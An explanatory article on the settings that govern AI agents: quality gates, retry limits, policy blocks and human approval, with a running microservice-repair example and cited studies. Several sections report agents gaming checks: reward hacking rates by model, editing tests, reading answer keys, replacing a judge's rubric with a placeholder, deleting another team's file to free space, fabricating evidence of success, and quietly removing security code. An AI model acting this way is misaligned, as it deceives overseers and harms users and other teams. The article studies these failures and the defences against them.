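# Settings that trade autonomy against safety in AI agents: quality thresholds, refinement limits and human oversight modes

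## How an AI agent works and which settings govern it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing and taking actions through tools. An action is one step with an effect outside the model, such as running a command, editing a file or sending an email. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, uses a similar definition but acknowledges that the field has not agreed on one. Most agents today consist of a large language model, which writes text, and an ordinary program around it, called the harness, which carries out the actions specified in that text.

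Whoever deploys an agent can limit what it does through a few settings. A quality threshold is the minimum score a result must reach, or the set of checks it must pass, before the harness accepts it. A refinement limit is the maximum number of times the agent may revise or retry before it must stop or hand over. A policy constraint forbids an action, or requires authorisation for it, whatever the agent's score or confidence. An oversight mode sets which steps a person approves, watches or reviews afterwards. All four restrict the agent's autonomy, meaning how much it does without a person's approval or intervention, but they take effect at different points in its work.

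### The agent loop

Agents work in a cycle:

1. The harness gives the model the task and a description of the available tools.
2. The model proposes an action by requesting the use of a tool.
3. The harness checks the proposal. Policy constraints and approval act here, before anything has happened: the harness blocks a forbidden action, and it holds back an action that needs consent until a person answers.
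4. The harness carries out the action.
5. The model receives the output and can see what changed.
6. When the model reports that it has finished, a checker scores the result. The quality threshold acts here.
7. If the score falls short, the agent revises its work and goes round again. The refinement limit caps this repetition. An agent that reaches the limit stops or escalates, that is, passes the decision to a person.

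Proposing, acting and observing usually repeat many times before there is a result to score. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. After each tool call, the harness appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model returns a message with no tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, so the closing message is a small part of what the agent produces. By then the tool calls may have changed the user's files, and those changes are often a coding agent's main output.

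Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build on its coding agent Claude Code, describes where a deployer can step in. A check before each tool call can refuse the call, and a check at the end of the run can validate the result. After a refusal, the run continues. The model receives the rejection as if it were the tool's output, and typically tries a different approach or reports that it cannot proceed. So a rule that blocks one command can still leave the model other ways to get the same effect.

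The guide also describes a cap on turns, which is easy to confuse with a limit on attempts. A turn is one round of tool use. In the guide's example, an agent has to fix failing tests. It runs the tests in the first turn, reads the code in the second, then edits the code and reruns the tests in the third. A cap of two turns would have stopped it before its first attempt at a fix.

### A running example: an agent that repairs an online service

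Consider an agent that repairs faults in an online shop. The shop runs as a set of small connected programs (engineers call them microservices), with one for the catalogue, one for payments and so on. When an alert arrives, the agent looks for the cause and tries to fix it. Its deployer has written this configuration:

```
quality_threshold: 0.8      # share of health checks that must pass
max_attempts: 3             # then hand over to an engineer
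forbidden: [delete]
needs_approval: [change_live_data]
```

Suppose checkout has become slow. The agent reads the logs, finds a full disk and proposes deleting old files. The harness blocks this because the configuration forbids deletion. The agent then proposes restarting the payment program. This needs no approval, so the harness does it. Six of ten health checks pass, a score of 0.6, so the first attempt has failed. On its second attempt, the agent traces the fault to a corrupted record in the live order database and proposes a correction. The harness holds the change until an engineer approves it. Nine checks now pass, and the agent closes the incident. If this attempt and a third had failed, an engineer would have taken over.

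Products of this kind exist, but the task is still hard for them. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) tested ten methods on a benchmark in which faults arrive continuously and overlap, as they do in a live service, and the best scored 41.3 out of 100. *SRE-Marathon* attributes the low scores more to repair than to diagnosis. Agents often located the fault, but as the load grew they rarely fixed it in time.

### Autonomy is separate from capability

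An agent's autonomy is how much its deployer lets it do alone, as distinct from its capability, which is what it can do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision in which the developer chooses how far the agent operates without its user's involvement. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak agent can have high autonomy if its job is simple and well bounded, such as running calculations unsupervised in the background all day.

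Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turned the distinction into a procedure at ExxonMobil. Reviewers first rate what an agent can do on a five-level scale, which sets a ceiling. They then choose an allowed level at or below it, based on the possible impact of the agent's actions, whether people can reverse them, and who is accountable for them. The company runs two agents one level below their ceilings. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data, similar to the shop's repair agent. It could carry out whole workflows unsupervised, but a badly judged repair can corrupt other data downstream, so a person approves the consequential steps. The other advises engineers on oil-field equipment and may not act, since nobody can undo a wrong sizing decision once the equipment is down the well. The paper reports no error rates for either agent, so the cases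 illustrate the reasoning but don't show that it reduced harm.

Reliability does not simply rise with capability, so a deployer cannot assume that each new model justifies looser settings. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks. They found that over 24 months of releases, accuracy improved greatly, but reliability, measured by how consistent, robust and predictable the agents were, improved only slightly.

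### Bad results and harmful actions

A bad result is a failure at the task, while a harmful action damages something whether or not the task succeeds. If the repair agent restarts the wrong program and checkout stays slow, the result is bad but the agent does little damage. Wiping the order history to restore checkout would be harmful, even if every health check then passed.

*OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, isolates this second situation. It contains 45 risky versions of 40 ordinary tasks that the agent could already complete. Each version keeps the original instructions but changes the surroundings so that an unsafe shortcut looks like a natural way to finish, while a safe path remains open. A test that checks only whether the agent finished could miss that it took the unsafe shortcut.

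A quality threshold catches bad results. It catches harm only if its checks cover that harm, and even then only after the agent has acted. Only a policy constraint or an approval requirement can stop an irreversible action before it happens.

Harm also varies in severity, which averages hide. Rabanser and colleagues score safety as one minus the product of how often an agent breaks a rule and how severe its violations are on average, with weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1.0 for high. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks, though few shop operators would consider the two equivalent. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because rare catastrophes disappear in an average.

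### Reversibility and the extent of damage

How bad an action can be depends largely on whether someone can undo it and on how much it touches. Bindschaedler (2026), in *Rebooting Microreboot*, built a repair system for microservices, and it is the closest published match to the running example. It sorts actions into four types:

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restartable | The system can safely repeat the action | Restarting a program |
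| Reversible | A fixed opposite action exists | Adding servers, then removing them |
| Compensatable | Undoing it takes a prepared extra step | Diverting traffic, then restoring it |
| Irreversible | Nothing undoes it | Deleting a database table |

The system blocks irreversible actions, including payments and messages to users, unless an operator authorises them separately. The reversibility labels describe how to recover from an action, not whether it is safe, since a reversible action can do harm in the minutes before anyone reverses it.

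An action's name also doesn't show how much the action will affect. In records from Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, Bindschaedler found that a single restart affected a median of 8 programs and a maximum of 177. The sample configuration lets the agent restart anything without asking, including a program that half the shop depends on. A limit on how many programs one repair may affect would close this gap.

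Irreversible actions seem to be rare in practice. Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents in late 2025 and early 2026 and classified 0.8% of them as irreversible, which is still about 8,000 calls. It used its own model to classify them and could not see what happened after each call.

### Trade-off curves and operating points

Return to the quality threshold of 0.8 and suppose that the repair agent makes 100 repairs, of which 80 are sound and 20 faulty. To keep the arithmetic simple, it gets one attempt at each, and every repair that fails the threshold goes to an engineer. With invented figures, the outcome might look like this:

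| Checker and threshold | Closed without a person | Faulty repairs among those | Sent to an engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original checker, 0.7 | 81 | 9 | 19 |
| Original checker, 0.8 | 64 | 4 | 36 |
| Original checker, 0.9 | 41 | 1 | 59 |
| Better checker, 0.8 | 73 | 1 | 27 |

The rows for the original checker are points on a trade-off curve, the set of combinations of autonomy and safety that a deployer can reach by moving one setting. The combination the deployer picks is the operating point. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 removes three false accepts (bad results that pass) but sends the engineers 23 more cases, 20 of which are false rejects (repairs that were fine). Lowering it to 0.7 lets more bad results pass but sends the engineers fewer cases. Moving the threshold never increases both autonomy and safety.

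The better checker yields both because it separates sound repairs from faulty ones more cleanly. A common measure of this separation is AUROC, the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the success has the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Moving the threshold doesn't change AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank the cases. Rabanser and colleagues apply it to agents' confidence in their own work, along with calibration, which measures whether cases with a stated confidence of 80% succeed 80% of the time. The shop's 0.8 means only that eight checks in ten passed, and the chance that the repair is sound could be higher or lower.

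Better checking and restrictions on the available actions can both make an agent safer at a given level of autonomy. Bindschaedler tested three versions of a repair agent, none of which required a person to approve each repair, on 100 simulated incidents each. Harm meant any action that worsened service by more than 10% for more than 30 seconds. With unrestricted command-line tools, the agent caused harm in 77% of incidents. This fell to 24% when the agent could choose only from seven predefined actions, which a small trusted program validated before running them. Adding a second model to review each plan reduced it to 4%. On small live test applications, the unrestricted agent caused harm in 90% of 30 incidents, while the version with both safeguards caused none in 60.

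Bindschaedler also raised and lowered the system's numerical limits by half, including a cap of 30 programs per repair, and harm rates did not change. This is weak support for the idea that the kind of control matters more than its exact setting, because the live test applications had only ten and eight programs, too few to reach even the halved cap of 15. The restrictions also took away the agent's freedom to improvise, and model processing added about 13 seconds, which more than doubled the repair time for programs that would have restarted by themselves in ten. Bindschaedler used GPT-4, a model from 2023, and the simulation's harm rates rest on estimates of how each action's effects would spread from program to program.

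Data from ordinary use provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic staff doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The models, product and users all changed over those months, so the figures cannot show which change caused these results. A higher success rate also does not necessarily mean greater safety.

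The deployer still chooses how to use an improved curve. The shop could keep the better checker and lower the threshold until four faulty repairs pass the check again. The entire gain would then be in autonomy.

### Names and defaults differ between systems

There is no standard set of these settings. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) found no standardised way even to classify or measure autonomy, and the five-level scales of Feng and colleagues and of Zheng and colleagues do not match. Settings with similar names can also follow different rules. Bindschaedler's system and the sample configuration both allow three attempts, but Bindschaedler's system counts plans that the validator rejects before anything runs, while the shop counts finished repairs that fail their checks.

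Defaults matter because they apply when nobody has made a choice. In Anthropic's developer guide, the caps on turns and spending both default to no limit, though Anthropic recommends a budget for agents in live systems. Microsoft sells a repair agent for its Azure cloud with two modes. In Review mode, a person approves changes to infrastructure, while in Autonomous mode the agent acts and reports afterwards. An earlier version of Microsoft's documentation, *Run modes*, gave Review as the default for incident response plans. The current version gives Autonomous as the default but still recommends Review for incidents in live systems. Even in Review mode, only infrastructure operations need approval, and the agent can send an email without asking anyone unless the deployer adds a separate rule.

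## Quality thresholds: when a result is good enough

A quality threshold, which engineers often call a gate, has no effect unless something scores the result. *Agent Capsules* (Ray, 2026) describes a system for running groups of agents in which the threshold defaults to 0.75 but no scoring component is set by default. A deployer who sets only the threshold therefore has no gate.

### Where the score comes from

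Tests, such as the shop's health checks, run the result and compare what happens with what should happen. They take little effort to run and are repeatable, but they cover only the behaviour someone thought to test. Static analysis checks code for patterns known to be dangerous, such as a database query built from raw user input, without running it. The score is the number of warnings, and the threshold is often zero. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the analyser's warnings go back to the model, which revises the code until no warnings remain or the budget runs out.

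Both methods leave many qualities unchecked. No program can test whether a report answers the question or an explanation makes sense, so deployers use a model judge, a second language model that scores the result against written criteria. The easiest score to get is the agent's own confidence in its work, but it is also the least independent. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), which gives practical rules for testing applications built on language models, advises against letting a model judge itself.

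Most deployers combine several sources, but averaging them can hide a serious failure. The shop averages its checks, so a repair that passes nine out of ten scores 0.9 even if the one it failed was whether customers are charged the right amount. A check that must never fail should be a separate condition, outside the average.

### False accepts and false rejects

In a hypothetical example, an agent produces 1,000 results, 800 good and 200 bad. A lenient threshold passes 95% of the good results and 40% of the bad ones, while a strict threshold passes 80% of the good results and 10% of the bad ones.

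| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Good results released | 760 | 640 |
| Bad results released (false accepts) | 80 | 20 |
| Good results refused (false rejects) | 40 | 160 |
| Bad results refused | 120 | 180 |
| Share of released results that are bad | 9.5% | 3.0% |

If every refused result goes to a person, the strict threshold requires 180 extra reviews and stops 60 more bad results, or three extra reviews for each additional bad result stopped. That is worthwhile if a bad result means a corrupted order database, but probably not if it means a clumsy sentence in an internal summary. These figures assume one attempt per result. Retries change them because each retry gives the agent another chance to get a bad result past the check.

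The last row also depends on what share of the agent's results were good before filtering. If only 500 of the 1,000 results were good, the strict threshold would release 400 good results and 50 bad ones, so 11.1% of the released results would be bad. That is a higher percentage than with the lenient threshold on the easier batch. A deployer who moves an agent to harder work without changing the threshold should therefore expect a larger share of the released results to be bad.

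Overall accuracy is a poor guide to choosing between the two thresholds. The lenient one makes the right decision in 880 cases and the strict one in 820, but the lenient one releases four times as many bad results. A gate that passed everything would still be right 80% of the time. *TAG* (2026), a framework for producing documents and code with agents, notes that if a model judge accepts work that an expert would reject, the deployer has removed both the expert and the quality gate. It recommends adjusting the judge until its pattern of acceptances and rejections matches the expert's, rather than only maximising accuracy.

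### Why 0.8 from one judge is not 0.8 from another

A judge's scores, like an agent's confidence, are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the results scored 0.8 turn out to be good. Few judges meet this standard without extra work, since a score of 0.8 is only a number a model wrote when asked to rate a result from 0 to 1.

Ray found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 0.17 lower than GPT-4o on the same material. One nearly identical pair of outputs got 0.725 from Opus and about 0.90 from GPT-4o, so with a threshold of 0.75 that work would fail with Opus as the judge and pass with GPT-4o. The two may be equally good at telling good work from bad, because two judges can rank every result in the same order and still use different parts of the scale. But a deployer who swaps one for the other effectively changes the threshold, even if the configuration stays the same. An update to the same judge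 can also have this effect, which is why *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends checking calibration again whenever the provider changes the model.

Judges are also noisy. Ray had each judge score the same prepared outputs seven times and estimated the smallest difference it could reliably detect, which was 0.030 for Opus and 0.065 for GPT-4o. A single score of 0.76 is therefore not clearly above a threshold of 0.75. In Ray's own results, *Agent Capsules* beat a hand-built rival by 0.020 on quality, which is less than Opus could reliably detect, so it is fair to call the result a tie.

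One remedy is to convert the judge's scores into the scores people would give. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that on most measures the ratio between human and judge scores was stable enough for a simple correction. In the retail domain, human and judge scores correlated above 0.9 for both judges tested. But the correction has to be fitted separately for each domain and measure, and the judge has to be chosen separately too, because GPT-4.1 was closer to people on some measures and GPT-5 on others.

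Another remedy is to choose the threshold from examples instead of trying to interpret the number. The deployer collects past results, has experts label them good or bad, and picks the most lenient threshold that keeps the error rate below a target. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds a statistical guarantee to this method. The deployer sets a tolerable error rate, α, and a tolerable chance, δ, that the guarantee fails. The procedure then finds a limit on the judge's uncertainty such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than a share α of its verdicts are wrong. When the judge's uncertainty about a case exceeds the limit, it searches the web for evidence, and if it is still too uncertain, the case goes to a person. The guarantee covers acceptances and rejections together, so a deployer who worries mainly about false acceptances would have to set a target for acceptances alone.

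Guarantees like this need a fair number of labels. Suppose a deployer fixes a threshold in advance and wants 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of accepted results are bad. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of seeing no bad results among *n* accepted ones would be 0.97ⁿ, which drops below 5% at *n* = 99. So the deployer needs 99 labelled accepted results with none of them bad, or more if some are bad. The calculation also assumes that future results resemble the labelled ones, and a new model or a new kind of fault can make that false.

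### SCAFFOLD-CEGIS: a gate that may have made things worse

Calibration makes a score more accurate for what it measures but doesn't help with properties the score leaves out. The most detailed evidence on that problem comes from code security. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model revises the same program ten times. They used 24 small Python and Java programs for jobs such as logging users in and querying databases, each with its own tests. Every program went through four separate chains of ten revisions, making 96 chains for each model. The requests were for new features in one chain, speed in another and better security in a third, while those in the fourth were vague.

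With GPT-4o and no gate, 43.7% of the chains had more vulnerabilities after ten revisions than at the start, according to a static analyser. Even when every request was for better security, the figure was 28.6%. Tests of three other models on the same chains counted only critical and high-severity flaws. Security worsened in 10.5% of chains for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. Because of the narrower count, these rates can't be compared with GPT-4o's and don't show that the problem is shrinking. All four models predate the current generation.

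Chen and colleagues' own system checks every revision in four ways:

1. The program must pass all its tests.
2. The static analyser must find no new serious flaws compared with the previous version.
3. The number of lines added and deleted must stay within a budget.
4. Protected pieces of code, which the system calls semantic anchors, must still be there.

The system is unusual in its use of anchors, which are the pieces of code that security depends on, such as functions that validate input or check permissions. Before each revision, a separate agent marks them, finding them by name, by known patterns, and by tracing the path from user input to sensitive operations such as database queries. If a revision fails any of the four checks, the system either sends the reasons back to the model for another try or restores the last accepted version.

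The main comparison used GPT-5-Nano and counted two kinds of damage. Damage was visible if the analyser found more serious flaws at the end of a chain than at the start, and hidden if security got weaker in ways the analyser doesn't detect. Claude Opus 4.5 looked for hidden damage by reviewing the code before and after each chain, but its reviews did not affect what the gates accepted.

| Method | Chains with visible damage | Chains with hidden damage |
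|---|---|---|
| No gate | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Security advice in the prompt | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| Model criticises and rewrites its own code | 11.5% | 10.4% |
| Gate: tests only | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Gate: static analysis only | 0% | 20.8% |
| Gate: tests and static analysis | 0% | 12.5% |
| Full four-part system | 0% | 2.1% |

The static-analysis gate worked perfectly on what it measured, but hidden damage rose from 12.5% to 20.8%. In one case that the anchors caught, the model was asked to simplify the code and deleted a function that validated user input. The analyser reported nothing because the database query still followed a safe pattern. In another, the model was asked to make the code faster and replaced specific error handling with an empty block that silently discarded every error.

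The percentages fit 96 chains per method, which would mean 12 affected chains without a gate, 20 with the static-analysis gate and 2 with the full system. Chen and colleagues report no significance test. If the chains are treated as independent, a gap as wide as 12 to 20 would appear by chance about one time in eight, so it is only weak evidence that the gate made things worse. The gap between 20 and 2 is far too wide to be chance. It is safer to conclude that the analyser alone gave no protection against hidden damage and the full system gave a lot. Even that conclusion depends on a model's review, because people confirmed only the cases used as illustrations.

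The protection reduced task completion from 100% without a gate to 77.1% with the full system. Without the component that turns rejections into advice for later attempts, completion fell further, to 66.2%.

### How a gate can worsen what it does not measure

Chen and colleagues' own figures don't support their suggestion that a clean scan may act as a signal that the code is safe enough, leading the model to attempt larger rewrites. The chains with the static-analysis gate changed 71,348 lines in total, compared with 71,998 for the chains with no gate.

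Selection is another possible explanation. Suppose the shop's health checks measure only speed. A repair that fixes a slow query passes eight of ten checks, and one that switches off fraud screening passes all ten. A threshold of 0.8 admits both repairs, but a threshold of 0.9 admits only the harmful one, because the agent can gain the last bit of speed only by giving up something the checks don't measure. An agent that keeps trying until it passes the higher threshold will tend to end up with a harmful repair.

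No experiment in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* isolates this mechanism, and the results are mixed. Hidden damage was highest with tests alone, but it was no worse with tests and static analysis together than with no gate. The selection argument does explain why raising the threshold is the wrong response to a missing check. The shop needs an anchor, in this case a check that fraud screening is still on.

### Agent Capsules: a floor under average quality

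*Agent Capsules* uses a quality threshold to decide how far a system may cut costs. When several agents work on a job, such as researching a company before an investment, each normally makes its own calls to a model. The system merges these calls to save money. Merging can spoil the output, because agents may lose access to their tools or compress several analyses into one shallow answer. A judge therefore scores the merged output, and the system averages the scores over the last ten runs by default. If the average falls below 0.75, the system tries a gentler form of merging or goes back to separate calls.

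Ray chose the 0.75 threshold by calibrating on one type of task and doesn't present it as a standard. The suggested thresholds are 0.85 for premium customers and 0.65 for those who care most about cost. Each stage of a job can also have its own threshold, so a deployer can set a higher one for the text a customer reads than for the notes behind it.

The cost-quality sweep in *Agent Capsules* varied how readily the system merges calls. Full merging saved 35% to 87% of tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. The gentler form, which lets each agent use its tools separately and merges only the reasoning afterwards, saved 16% to 72% and scored 0.06 to 0.21 higher at every setting. These results show deployers how much quality they give up for a given saving. They don't show how much it would cost to raise the quality floor from 0.75 to 0.85, because the sweep did not vary the floor.

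The quality floor determines whether the system saves any tokens. With Claude Haiku 4.5, merging could have saved 53% to 75% of tokens, but the best merged scores for the job's three stages were 0.717, 0.608 and 0.742. All were below the floor of 0.75, so the gate blocked merging and saved nothing. The last score missed by 0.008, well within the noise of the judge, Opus. If GPT-4o had been the judge and had scored the results 0.17 higher, the usual gap between the two, all three stages would have passed. Ray also reports that the system's choices matched those of an ideal controller in every case measured, but the ideal was defined by the same judge's scores, so the match is not evidence that the judge was right.

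Averaging scores is a reasonable way to control costs, but it doesn't prevent harm well, so a safety threshold has to apply to each result separately. Nine runs at 0.80 and one at 0.30 average exactly 0.75, and the system continues merging. For a repair agent in a live shop, the run at 0.30 could take down checkout.

### How reliable model judges are as gates

Model judges are already common in this role. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* cites a survey in which 92% of teams used them in their software testing and release pipelines. Evidence on their reliability is mixed, and much of the difference seems to depend on whether anything is being optimised to score well with the judge.

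Judges that only inspect finished work give fairly good results. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a set of programming problems on which agents could easily cheat, for example by writing the expected test answers into the program or by editing the test files. A model judge was highly effective at spotting the clear cases of cheating, and extra tests hidden from the agent added little.

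*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) used a judge to check how agents reached their results on simulated retail and airline tasks. A manual check of 150 of the judge's assessments found 89.3% of them correct. An error rate of about one in nine is tolerable for comparing models but uncomfortable for approving payments. Even so, the judge found many procedural violations that the ordinary success check had missed. When a success counted only if the agent had also followed proper procedure, GPT-5's success rate on the retail tasks fell from 0.79 to 0.58, Kimi-K2's from 0.61 to 0.27, and that of Mistral's model from 0.68 to 0.16. A deployer choosing between the last two by their original success rates would have picked Mistral's model, which broke procedure more often.

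LLM judges do much worse when a system searches for whatever raises their scores. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, ran loops for several months, mostly on contract review, in which one model rewrote another's instructions and an automatic evaluation determined whether the new version was better. Some agents scored 100% by reading answer keys left in their environment, although their true capability was 68%.

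In one loop meant to make a judge of code quality agree more closely with people, the optimising model replaced the judge's whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then produced text without any scores, and the harness silently filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the human ratings than the judge's real scores had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. Although every component had worked as designed, the loop adopted the empty guide as an improvement.

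Wahi still uses a model judge but no longer lets it make the final decision. Fixed mechanical checks run first, and the judge cannot overrule a failure. A change that passes both is applied, then kept only if the measured pass rate does not fall. This is a field report by one engineer, with test sets of 9 to 100 cases, and models supplied most of the reference labels for the code-quality work. It shows that these failures happen but does not establish how often. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* similarly recommends comparing judges with human labels before using them for screening, and not relying on them for final approval where the stakes are high.

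### Passing the check without doing the task

Agents can also exploit a check during ordinary work, with no second model searching for weaknesses. Researchers call this reward hacking. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant.

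| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then ended the task. A check that measured free space would have passed the result. The habit of passing checks without doing the work properly often comes from training. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan explaining that if passing a check earns the reward, a model can learn to pass the check and skip the work.

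A stricter threshold offers little protection against cheating, because a successful cheat can score full marks. In the earlier example of 1,000 invented results, 40 of the 200 bad ones might be cheats with perfect scores. That would be 4% of all results, close to the rate for the two Claude models. Both thresholds would pass all 40 cheats, and pass the other 160 bad results at the same rates as before. The lenient threshold would then release 104 bad results, or 12% of what it passes. The strict one would release 56, or 8%, up from 3% without the cheats.

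The exact rates should be treated with some caution because each model faced only 25 scenarios. Faisal gives an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which leaves its rank among the better models unclear but still separates it from the worst. Rates also depend on the test. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time and Grok 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Deployers can use such figures to compare models, but the rate in their own systems will depend on how easy their checks are to fool.

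Some defences against cheating don't depend on the threshold. The deployer can keep tests and answer keys where the agent cannot read or change them, and treat any edit to a test file as a failure. Wahi also plants canary cases, which no honest agent can pass, so an agent that scores 100% on a set containing one has cheated.

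## Refinement limits: how often an agent may try again

An agent with no refinement limit can keep trying until a result passes its quality check, and that result may be a bad one the check missed. If the limit is too low, the agent gives up on work it would have finished.

### The loop and its stopping conditions

A harness with a full set of stopping conditions runs a loop like this:

```
save the state of the system
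repeat up to max_attempts times:
    let the agent produce or revise a result
    if the system is in an unsafe state:  roll back and escalate
    if the result passes the check:       release it and finish
    if money or time has run out:         leave the loop
    if there was no progress:             leave the loop
stop, roll back or escalate
```

The unsafe-state test comes before the quality check because a repair can pass the check while doing damage elsewhere. In the online shop, an unsafe state might be a sudden rise in failed payments. The harness also has to check the money and time limits during an attempt, before each tool call, since a single attempt can use up the whole budget. To detect a lack of progress, the harness can compare scores, or look for the same error or an unchanged result twice in a row. It can also count blocked actions and return to manual approval after several.

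The deployer decides what happens when the agent reaches its limit. If the agent simply stops, the work stays unfinished. In the tests of *Scrouting* (2026), the harness submits whatever code exists when the agent reaches 50 model calls or $2, while *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) ends runs that exceed the limit and counts them as failures. Unfinished code does no harm in a benchmark, but a half-finished repair can leave a shop worse off than the original fault did.

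Rolling back restores an earlier state, but it can't reverse a payment or unsend an email. The deployer also has to choose which version to restore. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested one rule on recorded runs of coding agents. If an agent changed its code after its tests had passed for the last time, the harness restored the last passing version. This raised the success rate by at most 0.4 percentage points.

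Escalation works only if the person receives an accurate account. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that coding agents fabricated evidence of success in 26% of their failed runs. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) requires an agent that cannot verify its work to mark it as unverified and name what blocked verification. A deployer can also attach the harness's log, which the agent does not write.

### Starting again or revising

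After a failure, an agent can start from scratch or revise its last version. Revising keeps the good parts but can also keep the mistake.

In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) compared the two on a simulated robot arm. A small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, wrote programs to lift and stack cubes. The researchers allowed up to five retries for each of 252 failed programs, resetting the scene every time.

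| What the model did on each retry | Failures solved within five retries |
|---|---|
| Wrote a new program without feedback | 68.3% |
| Wrote a new program with short instructions matched to the failure | 85.3% |
| Wrote a new program with instructions for a different failure | 86.1% |
| Edited the failed program, with matched instructions | 21.4% |

Instructions for the wrong failure helped as much as those for the right one, so they probably worked as general advice about the task. Such advice can also go in the initial prompt. In a separate test on 700 new scenes, including it there raised first-attempt success from 19.3% to 36.9%, although the wording of the request changed too. But on a task where the arm had to grip a nut by its rim, an instruction to grip objects at the centre reduced recovery from 97.5% to 82.5%.

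The poor result for editing is harder to interpret because that condition showed the model its old code and also changed the request. A larger model solved 52 of 55 stacking failures with or without the instructions, so the differences may shrink as models improve.

A live system doesn't reset between attempts, so the shop's second repair starts from whatever state the first one left. The harness has to roll back the first repair before the agent can start again. The agent may also need a new diagnosis. In *Failure as a Process*, agents that had settled on a wrong cause kept trying plausible repairs based on it, and further attempts were unlikely to help.

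Repeating a single operation after a technical fault, such as a lost connection, needs a separate rule. The operation may already have taken effect, and repeating a payment could charge a customer twice. The harness in *Knowing When to Stop* automatically repeats only certain failed operations, such as some in Git, a version-control tool. For others, including edits, it runs a harmless command to check whether the connection is back, then leaves the next step to the agent. The rule did not significantly change task success on 102 tasks. With one type of temporary fault, the agent recovered every time even without the rule.

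### How retries let bad results through

Suppose that 10% of an agent's attempts are good, and that the check passes 90% of good results and 10% of bad ones. Attempts are independent, and the harness releases the first result that passes. A single attempt then has three possible outcomes:

- The harness releases a good result: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.
- It releases a bad result: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.
- Nothing passes: 1 − 0.18 = 0.82.

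The agent reaches attempt *k* only if the previous *k* − 1 all failed the check, which has probability 0.82ᵏ⁻¹. Adding up the chances of a bad release over *n* attempts gives

0.09 × (1 + 0.82 + … + 0.82ⁿ⁻¹) = 0.5 × (1 − 0.82ⁿ).

The formula for good releases is identical.

| Attempts allowed | Good result released | Bad result released | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| 2 | 16% | 16% | 67% |
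| 3 | 22% | 22% | 55% |
| 5 | 31% | 31% | 37% |
| 10 | 43% | 43% | 14% |

Raising the limit from one attempt to five more than triples the number of bad releases. It also cuts the share of cases that reach a person from 82% to 37%, so a deployer who watched only the engineers' workload would see the change as a success. At every limit, half of the harness's releases are bad, because extra attempts lead to more releases but don't improve the check.

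In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) proves the general version. Let *a* be the chance that an attempt is good and passes the check, and *s* the chance that it passes at all. The chance of releasing a good result within *n* attempts is (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ), which cannot exceed *a*/*s*. Only a better agent or a better check can raise that ceiling. A retry limit matters most when an agent usually fails. If instead 80% of attempts were good and the check stayed the same, five attempts would release a good result 97% of the time and a bad one 2.7% of the time.

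Real attempts are rarely independent, because some tasks are much harder than others. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B, an older and smaller model, solved problems from a mathematics benchmark on an average of 27% of its attempts. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

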